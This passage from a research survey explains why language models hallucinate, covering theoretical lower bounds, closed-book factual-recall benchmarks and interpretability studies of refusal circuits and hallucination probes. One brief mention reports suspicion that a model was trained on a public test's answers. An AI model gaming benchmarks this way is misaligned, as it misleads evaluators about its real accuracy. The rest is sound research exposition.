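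Pretraining discourages that kind of departure. Kalai and colleagues show that their *d* equals the rate at which the training loss would change if one scaled up or down the probabilities of all the texts that the model judges valid. If *d* were large, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so training would tend to find it. Post-training has other objectives. In a test by OpenAI that both papers reproduce, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. (This is calibration in the ordinary sense, which may behave differently from the measures in the theorems.)

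The singleton bound therefore sets a minimum hallucination rate for base models. A deployed model can hallucinate less by giving up guesses, but each one it gives up moves its output further from the frequencies of real text. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains in deployed models to a separate cause, the way tests score abstention.

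Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this trade-off in simulations where they controlled the training data. Hallucination started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the singleton share. They then miscalibrated the models by giving some training examples extra weight. Doing this for 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases, and the effect was greatest when singletons were common. The results support the bound's arithmetic, although the models were far simpler than a chatbot.

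### Accuracy against coverage

Another line of theory doesn't use probabilities. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) imagine a program that receives an endless series of valid strings from an unknown language, never sees an invalid one and gets no feedback on its output. Earlier work had shown that such a program can't in general identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid.

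Suppose the strings are numbers, the examples so far are 4, 8 and 12, and the language is either all even numbers or all multiples of four. The program can safely output 16, which belongs to both. But if the language is the even numbers, a program that only outputs numbers that belong to both will never output 6. Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) studied this loss of coverage. Kalai and colleagues summarise the results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

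This is a limit on combining true answers with broad coverage. A user who wants true answers may accept the narrow coverage of a database of verified answers. The number example also depends on a pattern. The program knows the candidate languages in advance, so it can work out that 16 is safe. Birthdays have no such pattern, so a program can't work out a stranger's birthday from a list of other people's.

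### Giving up calibration is not enough

Can a model keep producing new statements and avoid hallucination simply by giving up calibration? Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that for patternless facts it can't. They keep Kalai and Vempala's setting, including the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and define a model's innovation rate as the probability that its output is absent from the training data. Let *K* be the largest possible number of true statements and *U* the number of unseen ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

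hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(δ*U*))

If *K*/*U* is one in a million and δ is 1%, the factor in brackets is 0.9999. A model that produces something new 5% of the time therefore produces a falsehood almost 5% of the time, whether or not it is calibrated. Because falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, nearly all of the model's guesses are false if it spreads them widely, and if it assigns a high probability to one unseen statement, that statement is probably false too.

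Das and Srivastava also restate the result in terms of missing mass, but this version is too weak to be useful, unlike the one based on innovation. For a calibrated model, the missing-mass bound divides the missing mass by roughly the number of facts in the world, so with a million facts, a missing mass of 20% guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least 0.00002%.

The theorem still permits abstention, because a model that repeats known facts and otherwise outputs a stock phrase like "I don't know" never innovates. It also depends on a strange definition of truth, in which a "fact" is anything that the source of the training text might contain and everything else is a hallucination. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as false. Chatbots constantly produce new sentences, and many are paraphrases or correct inferences, which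 the theorem's assumptions exclude.

The experiment in the paper has the same weakness. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed closely followed the share that were new. But the failures were texts that did not pass for reviews, which differ from plausible false statements such as a wrong birthday. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

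### When memory is too small

All the bounds so far concern facts missing from the training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, assume instead that the model has seen every true fact in training and may treat everything else as false, so its only difficulty is limited memory. Limited memory could explain errors about facts that the data repeats, including the invented references that Kalai and Vempala's bound does not explain.

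In this setting a model's task is to accept true claims and reject false ones. The facts are a random selection from a vast number of plausible claims, so the model has to remember them because no rule can pick them out. Guo and Li prove that if a model accepts every true fact and stores *b* bits of information per fact, it must also accept at least about one in 2ᵇ of the false claims. A bit is enough information to settle one yes-or-no question. With 10 bits per fact, the model must accept about one in 1,024 false claims, and with 20 bits, about one in a million.

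They prove a stronger result for models that rate claims by probability. The standard training loss severely penalises a model for giving a true claim low probability. When memory is limited, the only way to minimise that loss is to give most falsehoods zero confidence and give all the facts and the remaining falsehoods the same high confidence. No confidence threshold can then separate those remaining falsehoods from the facts. This helps explain why a model might be confidently wrong where one would expect it to be unsure.

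Guo and Li tested this on small transformers (about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters) that had to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings from all others. The models gave some false strings the same high scores as true ones, and the scores carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with about two billion parameters, on 10,000 identifiers that were either random 13-digit numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). This time the excess over the minimum was between 14% and 22%. Pretraining sped up learning but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off between information and errors.

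### Whether the storage limit survives abstention

The storage theorem does not assume calibration, and it allows a model to reject claims it is unsure of. The objection that rules out the Kalai-Vempala bound for deployed models therefore does not apply to it. But the theorem proves only a trade-off between false acceptances, forgotten facts and memory.

Take 10,000 true 13-digit numbers among the ten trillion possible ones, and a model with 10 bits per fact. The theorem gives these minimums:

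| True numbers the model accepts | Share of false numbers it accepts | False numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 | about 10 billion |
| 90% | about 1 in 3,200 | about 3 billion |
| 50% | about 1 in 4 million | about 2.4 million |

Forgetting half the facts lets a model use twice as many bits for each of the rest, which cuts the false acceptance rate by a factor of about 4,000. Guo and Li interpret the theorem as ruling out any useful system free of hallucination, because reducing false acceptances to exactly zero takes unlimited memory. But the memory needed is unlimited only as the number of possible claims tends to infinity. In the example, about 31 bits per fact would store the whole list with no errors of either kind. Identifying a known person's birthday among 365 dates takes fewer than nine bits.

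How much memory limits real models is an empirical question. The small transformers stored about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold more than 60 billion of the 13-digit numbers exactly, if it stored nothing else. Guo and Li argue that the capacity available for rare facts is far smaller. Models learn grammar and common patterns first because these reduce the training loss more, and developers use training methods that discourage pure memorisation. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025) with 400,000 synthetic profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, was only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times in the training data. An even smaller model, with 7.2 million parameters, hallucinated about almost all of them.

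Accepting a false claim is also different from stating one. The theorem counts all false claims equally, while a model that answers a question produces only a few candidate answers. Guo and Li observe that retrieval removes the limit more directly, by keeping the facts outside the model's parameters.

### Rules and facts share one budget

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Gengze Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also covers knowledge that follows rules. Given that Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that has learned the rule can infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother. It has to store the two facts and the rule, but not the conclusion.

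They prove that the information a model retains about its training data divides exactly into three parts: what it has learned about the rules, what it remembers of the facts that no rule explains, and a record of which examples were in the training set. The record does not help the model answer questions. Suppose the total is 100,000 bits and there are 10,000 unexplained facts. If the rules take 20,000 bits and the record takes 10,000, seven bits are left for each fact. To accept all the facts, the model must also accept at least one in every 128 false claims. With ten bits per fact, that minimum would be one in 1,024.

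They also trained models on artificial facts with the same structure, using abstract symbols in place of people and family relations. Increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 made models of a given size accept more falsehoods. Adding more examples of inferred facts did not always help, and sometimes made it harder for models to tell the original facts from falsehoods. Both effects were weaker in larger models. The experiments did not measure the three parts separately, so they support the theory only in outline. Because the effects weakened as models grew, the results are better evidence that reducing these errors takes larger models than that there is a permanent minimum error rate.

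### Discoveries come from the same place

A scientific discovery is also a statement that the training data lacks. Under Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption, a model would almost never produce a true statement of this kind. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the assumption can't hold for science, because existing knowledge makes some conjectures much more likely than others. They note that during their work, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

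Their version of the theory adds a "frontier" of plausible conjectures, each with some intermediate chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model that guesses on the frontier will average one hallucination per discovery. If the chance is one in ten, the model will average nine. With some further assumptions, the singleton share sets both an upper and a lower bound on discovery, so data with more singletons should lead to more discoveries as well as more errors.

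To test this, they trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to name materials with specified properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%, and tested the models on materials that entered a public database after the training snapshot. The number of correct predictions rose steadily with the share of one-time combinations, as it did in a similar task about editing DNA sequences. The effect remained when they held the number of different element combinations fixed, so variety alone doesn't explain it. Hallucinations rose along with discoveries in gpt-oss-20b when it was tested on held-out materials from the same snapshot as the training data.

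After three or five passes over the same training data, extra singletons no longer brought extra discoveries, and calibration error grew with the singleton share, as the theory predicts. The measure of success is strict, since a suitable material counts as a failure if it isn't the one on record. "Singleton" here means a rare combination of elements, which can include several materials, so the experiment tests a close variant of the theorem.

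These results give a reason not to suppress every guess. When a guess can be checked, for example by a laboratory test or a proof checker, a wrong one wastes some time but a right one may be valuable. Someone who asks for a stranger's birthday has no such check, so a guess doesn't help them.

### What the bounds predict

Developers of commercial models rarely release their training data, so outsiders usually can't count singletons. They can use substitutes, such as how often a person or place appears on the web. With these substitutes, ordinary tests can check several of the theories' predictions.

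Base models should hallucinate most about types of fact that texts rarely repeat, at a rate close to the singleton share, and very little about famous facts or simple arithmetic. Assistants that are allowed to abstain should make fewer errors than their base models, but should also withhold some answers they would have got right. Retrieving documents should help both with facts missing from the training data and with facts the model did not retain, if the documents contain the answer.

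Comparing models of different sizes should separate the two explanations. If limited memory is the main cause, larger models should make fewer errors about facts in their training data, with the clearest improvement on facts that appeared only a few times. If missing data is the main cause, a larger model trained on the same text should learn no birthdays that the text lacks, and could improve only by abstaining more often. Neither explanation would account for a very large model's confident errors about facts that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

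## Tests of factual recall

In a closed-book test, a model answers factual questions from memory, without documents, search or other tools. The singleton and storage proofs describe a similar situation, except that in the test the model may abstain. Accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, so the more informative tests count them separately. The main one is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

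### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions, which covers 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then revised or discarded the unclear ones. For example, it narrowed a question about "remoteness of damage" in contract law to a 2020 Privy Council case, because many cases have addressed the subject. Jackson and colleagues also tested models from many companies on the questions and used the results to keep the set difficult.

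The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong. A second model then grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are

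- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. Guessing raises the expected score if the guess is more likely right than wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so it can be high even if the model is rarely wrong.

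In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored two points lower on average, but the median drop was only 0.6.

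Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private and publishes a sample. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that, across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average, which shows that the public sample is representative. This is weaker evidence that models have not trained on the answers, because the company made the comparison when it launched the new version, before developers had much chance to train on the new sample. If a later model scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, that will suggest it trained on the public ones.

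### From November 2025 to the latest results

When the test first appeared, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points, answering 36% of questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered more questions correctly, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions. That made about 49% of all its responses wrong, for a net score of about −10. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

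In the latest results for version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The best model now gives more than six right answers for each wrong one, up from about one. The two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score slightly lower on the new one, so the change of questions does not explain the improvement.

Claude Fable 5.2's entry is labelled "Default Fallback", meaning that another model may answer some of the questions. When an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, launched in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that 9% of the test's questions were sent to Claude Opus 4.8. The score for Claude Fable 5.2 therefore reflects the service customers get rather than a single model's memory.

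### The arithmetic behind the hallucination rate

If Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and its net score (correct minus incorrect answers) is 67, then about 12 answers are wrong and the other 9 are partially correct or not attempted. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21 that weren't fully correct, is 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results for three other models on the same version. The table shows them per 100 questions, with some figures calculated from the published scores and rounded.

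| Model and reasoning effort | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4–5 | 37–38 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score and the worst hallucination rate in the table. Its hallucination rate is five times Gemini 4 Carbon's, but it gives fewer than three times as many wrong answers. The gap is smaller still in the share of given answers that are wrong, which is what users mostly care about. Excluding partial answers, that share is about 13% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

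A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 10 out of the 40 it didn't get right, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 25 of the 30 it abstained on, it still makes 10 errors, but its rate becomes 10 out of 15, or 67%. A model that knows little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis lists for version 1.1, at 8%, which it could achieve by abstaining on most of what it doesn't know.

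Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of one point, Claude Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 67 to 54. With a confidence target of 90%, the penalty is nine points, and Claude Fable 5.2 would score −29 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 17. The two would tie at a penalty of about 2.8 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of 74%. These projections assume that neither model would change its behaviour if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

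The net scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon are two points apart, but one model gives about eight times as many wrong answers as the other and makes up for them with more right ones. Someone who can easily check the answers may prefer the model with more right answers, and someone who can't should prefer the other.

### Reasoning helps recall, but can also encourage guessing

Many current models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much effort goes into it. Artificial Analysis lists each setting separately. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate on the latest version of the test, at 4%. At high effort, its rate is 11%. Nobody has measured a model that combines the 4% rate from the medium setting with the 58% accuracy from the high setting, which together would mean fewer than two wrong answers in 100 and a score of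 56.

More effort does not always raise the rate. When Claude Fable 5.2 goes from high to maximum effort, its accuracy rises from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, so it gives about one fewer wrong answer per 100 questions. Reasoning can help a model find a fact it would otherwise miss, much as listing an actor's films may help a person remember the actor's name. It may also lead the model to answer on a hunch when it would otherwise have abstained. The balance between these effects varies by model.

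OpenAI's o3 drew attention to the second effect in April 2025. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about public figures, o3 answered 33% of the questions falsely, up from 16% for its predecessor, o1. A smaller model, o4-mini, reached 48%. But o3 also got more answers right than o1, 59% against 47%, though some commentators concluded that reasoning models were becoming less truthful. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, a net increase of 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones, so it would have scored five points lower on a scale like AA-Omniscience's net score.

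Some later models scored well despite high hallucination rates. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the original AA-Omniscience questions in January 2026 with 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. It scored 13 points by guessing at almost everything and being right slightly more often than wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 later scored seven points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50%, because its gains in knowledge outweighed the penalty for wrong guesses.

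In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 15% on the original questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It gave about four fewer right answers in 100 than Gemini 3 Pro, but about 33 fewer wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 63% accuracy, up from 39% for GPT-5, and its wrong answers fell from about 49 in 100 to about 19. The rise in errors with o3 was therefore not a lasting consequence of reasoning. Developers can greatly reduce guessing while losing few right answers, although these comparisons can't show which changes in training made the difference.

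Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell again, from 15% to 4%, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. This may be because Artificial Analysis had corrected faulty questions. If a model answers only when it is nearly certain, a large share of its recorded errors may be cases where the official answer is wrong. But other questions changed too, so this explanation is a guess. A test like this can barely detect a difference of a few wrong answers in 100.

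### Rare facts and facts that models fail to retrieve

Both explanations for errors on rare facts, missing data and limited memory, predict that accuracy falls as facts become rarer. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in earlier models in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. Rare facts might also be harder for some other reason, so they retrained a smaller model without some of the documents. Its accuracy fell on the questions those documents covered, which is good evidence that frequency itself matters.

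*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) used the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a proxy for its frequency in the training data. On about 14,000 questions, larger models did better on popular subjects but only slightly better on obscure ones. This seems to conflict with the prediction that extra memory should help most with facts that appear only a few times. The models may have been too small to learn such rare facts, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment with synthetic profiles.

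Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) doesn't provide a similar curve for current models because it breaks down results by subject, not by how often a fact appears in text. It did report at launch that larger open-weight models were generally more accurate, but not always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than some larger models because it guessed less. We would expect accuracy to rise with size if memory were a constraint, but larger models also tend to have more training data, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

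A 2026 study by researchers at Google Research and the Technion separates facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but fails to produce. The researchers profile what the model can do with each fact instead of scoring one answer to one question. Dickson (2026) reports in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. With more reasoning, models recovered up to 65% of the facts they could not recall directly.

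Out of 100 such facts, then, a model lacks between two and five and fails to recall about 33 directly. Reasoning recovers at most about 21 of those, which leaves at least 12. Missing data and limited memory can explain why a model lacks a fact, but lacking the fact accounts for only a small part of these failures. Neither theory covers a model that has a fact but can't recall it. Such recall failures could also explain some confident errors about well-documented facts, which the proofs don't explain.

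The study is evidence against a high, fixed error floor for the kind of facts it tested, because extra computation removes many of the failures without adding knowledge. How far this evidence applies to rarer facts depends on which facts the study tested.

A similar difference appears in HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many academic fields. Half the questions mainly require reasoning and half mainly require knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but got 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions right, respectively. The two halves may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but the result is consistent with models being better at working out answers than at remembering facts.

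### SimpleQA Verified and the effect of the instructions

SimpleQA Verified consists of 1,000 short questions about subjects such as politics, science, art and sport. Google made it from OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answers. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) gives accuracies of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, as of December 2025. Accuracy alone doesn't measure a model's tendency to guess, and Gemini 3 Pro guessed at almost everything on AA-Omniscience.

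Google's official score for SimpleQA Verified penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30, the shares are 60% and 86%, and the score is 71%. Another guess raises this score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, or about 35%. The threshold is 50% for AA-Omniscience's net score and zero for plain accuracy. Because the three scores reward different degrees of caution, a developer who trains a model to do well on one may make it do worse on another.

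The research group Epoch AI also runs the test, but reports only the share of correct answers. At first, its prompt contained only the question. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions with that prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Accuracy partly measured willingness to guess, so in August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction presenting the task as a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

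A sentence or two of instructions can thus nearly eliminate abstention. AA-Omniscience instead tells models to answer only if they are confident. A hallucination rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model. Ordinary users seldom give either instruction, so their results may fall between the two.

Models may also have been trained on the test's answers, since anyone can download the questions. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was. A model that has memorised the answers may still be no more accurate than its rivals on other rare facts.

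### FACTS and questions about a document

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite combines four tests. One covers closed-book trivia, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The others cover questions that need web searches, questions about images, and answers based on a document in the prompt. The overall score is the average accuracy across all four. In December 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%.

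The average is sometimes a misleading measure of factual recall, because models generally did worst on images. Closed-book recall improved faster than the average suggests. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 35% on closed-book questions and by 55% on questions that allowed search. The figures are a year old, and later AA-Omniscience results suggest that newer models would do better, at least on closed-book questions.

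Unlike the closed-book part, the document part of FACTS measures faithfulness to a document the model is given, so missing data or limited memory can't explain an unsupported claim. Artificial Analysis runs a harder document test called GDP.pdf, which the company Surge AI created. It has 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages in total. The model receives the text of every page and, where possible, an image of it, and must answer in one go without tools. A second model checks the answer against about 13 criteria per task, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets all of them.

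Artificial Analysis reported that the best score in October 2026 was 33%, from a model called Muse Wonder Full. A model that met each of 13 criteria independently with a probability of 92% would meet all of them about a third of the time, so a score of 33% does not mean that two thirds of the model's statements were false. A model can also fail by leaving something out, which is not a hallucination.

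The scoring can also miss hallucinations, because the model that checks the answers is given one criterion at a time and never the document. It may therefore miss an invented detail that no criterion covers. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work, addresses this problem. According to Artificial Analysis, it compares everything the model produces with the source documents, and one material hallucination cancels all credit for the task, even if the work meets every other requirement. That standard is closer to the right one for someone who has to sign a legal document.

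### Hard questions and ordinary use

Test designers choose hard questions because easy ones don't separate good models, and they don't try to sample what people ordinarily ask. Claude Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers in 100 therefore don't show how often it misleads its users. If one in 50 of a user's questions were as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, and the model always got the rest right, the user would see about one wrong answer in 400 questions. A tax specialist who asks only about obscure provisions could see far more.

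Choosing hard questions can also exaggerate progress. The original SimpleQA questions were difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering partly targeted GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Epoch AI. If two models each get 90% of all questions right but make unrelated errors, then on a test made only of the first model's errors, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good. Newer models have some of this advantage over the models used as filters. This can't account for all the improvement on AA-Omniscience, whose designers used models from many companies and later replaced many of the questions, but it makes the size of the improvement less certain.

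Finally, each question in the closed-book tests requires only one short fact. If a model writes a biography containing 50 claims, and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is about 39%. Short-answer scores are a poor guide to how models perform on such texts, so HalluHard and similar tests evaluate longer answers over several turns of conversation.

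## Experiments on whether models can recognise what they do not know

A model can decline the right questions only if it has some internal signal that separates the facts it can produce from the ones it can't. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that such a signal exists. Kalai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the 4,326 questions of the original SimpleQA twice. With no extra instructions, the model answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the other 63.2%. When told that abstaining earned no credit and asked for its best guess, it declined almost none, and answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% incorrectly.

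The second condition produced about 62 more answers per 100 questions, of which only about six were right. If the instruction did not change the answers the model was already giving, the model was right on 43% of the questions it had chosen to answer, and its guesses were right on about 9% of those it had declined. The model's choice of when to answer is a useful but coarse signal of what it knows, because more than half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong.

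### A refusal that is on by default

Anthropic's researchers looked for the mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and published their findings on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. They studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with a particular concept. They mapped how features strengthen or weaken one another as the model produces an answer, then tested the map by artificially increasing or decreasing the features' activity and observing how the output changed.

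They started with an obscure name, Michael Batkin. Without the usual dialogue format, Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved like a base model and completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". In the dialogue format, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers traced the difference to a circuit that works roughly like this:

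1. Features that mark the text as a conversation with an assistant activate "can't answer" features. This happens whatever the question is, so refusal is the default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. Names therefore count as unfamiliar by default too.
3. A famous name, such as Michael Jordan, also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

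Meanwhile, the word "sport" activates a separate pathway that pushes the model to name a sport, whether or not it has the right one stored. If the refusal fails, the model can give a plausible guess instead.

Raising the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, or in some cases chess. Lowering them for Jordan sometimes produced words like "Underspecified". However, raising the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The cases they published were ones where their method worked, but it often failed in others.

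The same circuit can misfire. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and this was enough to prevent a refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused.

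The circuit thus responds to whether a name is familiar, but answering the question requires knowing a paper's title. Anthropic's researchers leave open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper access to what the model has stored or is just a guess based on the name. Either way, it offers an explanation for invented references, which the singleton bound does not predict. A name can appear often enough in the training data to switch off the refusal even when the model cannot name a paper by that person.

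### A familiar name and a correct fact are different things

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. They found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 2B, including one that responds to athletes the model can recall facts about. By adjusting such features, they could make a model refuse questions about people it recognised, or invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They also found features whose activity predicted wrong answers.

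*Do I Know This Entity?* tested these features only in English. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, extended the experiment to Arabic and found that the same kind of steering works. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the recognition features affect this wrong answer just as they affect right ones. A model that abstained only on unfamiliar names would therefore still make this error.

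An "I don't know" feature can also be active when the model has the answer. In an August 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers described a prompt that led Claude to play a young child. The role increased the feature's activity, although Claude could answer the question by default. Software that used this feature to detect ignorance would wrongly conclude that the model did not know the answer.

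### Reading errors from internal activity

Another approach is to train a detector on the model's internal activity without first working out what the features mean. The simplest detector is a linear probe. As *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes it, the probe takes the model's hidden state, *u*, which is a long list of numbers from one layer at one position in the text. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

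probability of hallucination = σ(*w* · *u*)

where *w* is the list of weights and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes only the weights and leaves the language model alone. A probe can read the hidden state before the model answers, which would let software stop a bad answer in advance, or afterwards, when the state also reflects what the answer contains.

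*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared probes with three other detection methods on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Across four sets of questions and claims, the hidden states of truthful and hallucinated answers were linearly separable, most clearly in the middle-to-late layers (13 to 18 out of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models).

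Probes are difficult to transfer to new material. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) studied models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters and found that hallucination mostly shows up as a shift of the average hidden state in one direction, which explains why simple probes do as well as elaborate ones. It evaluates detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hallucination than to a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

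On matched pairs of examples, the direction gave an AUROC of 0.943. On text that models had generated themselves, the same direction's AUROC fell to 0.477, no better than chance. The direction that marked hallucination in the generated text was almost at right angles to the first one. Directions also differed between subject areas. Because the probes are simple, a few labelled examples from a new subject are enough to recalibrate them. A bank that answers the same kinds of question every day can easily collect and label these examples, but doing so is hard for the long tail, where nobody knows in advance which subjects will come up.

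A successful probe also doesn't prove that a model can recognise what it does not know. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on a separate "observer" model that read other models' answers, to detect claims that the source material did not support. The probe scored 0.894 across all answers pooled and 0.859 when averaged by type of task. The pooled score is higher partly because some tasks and some models produce more hallucinations than others, so recognising the task already helps. The observer had no access to the other models' internal activity, so the evidence of error must have been in the text. This helps users of closed models, whose internals only the developer can read. But the observer must be able to judge the claim, and the study does not cover specialised fields such as medicine, law and finance.

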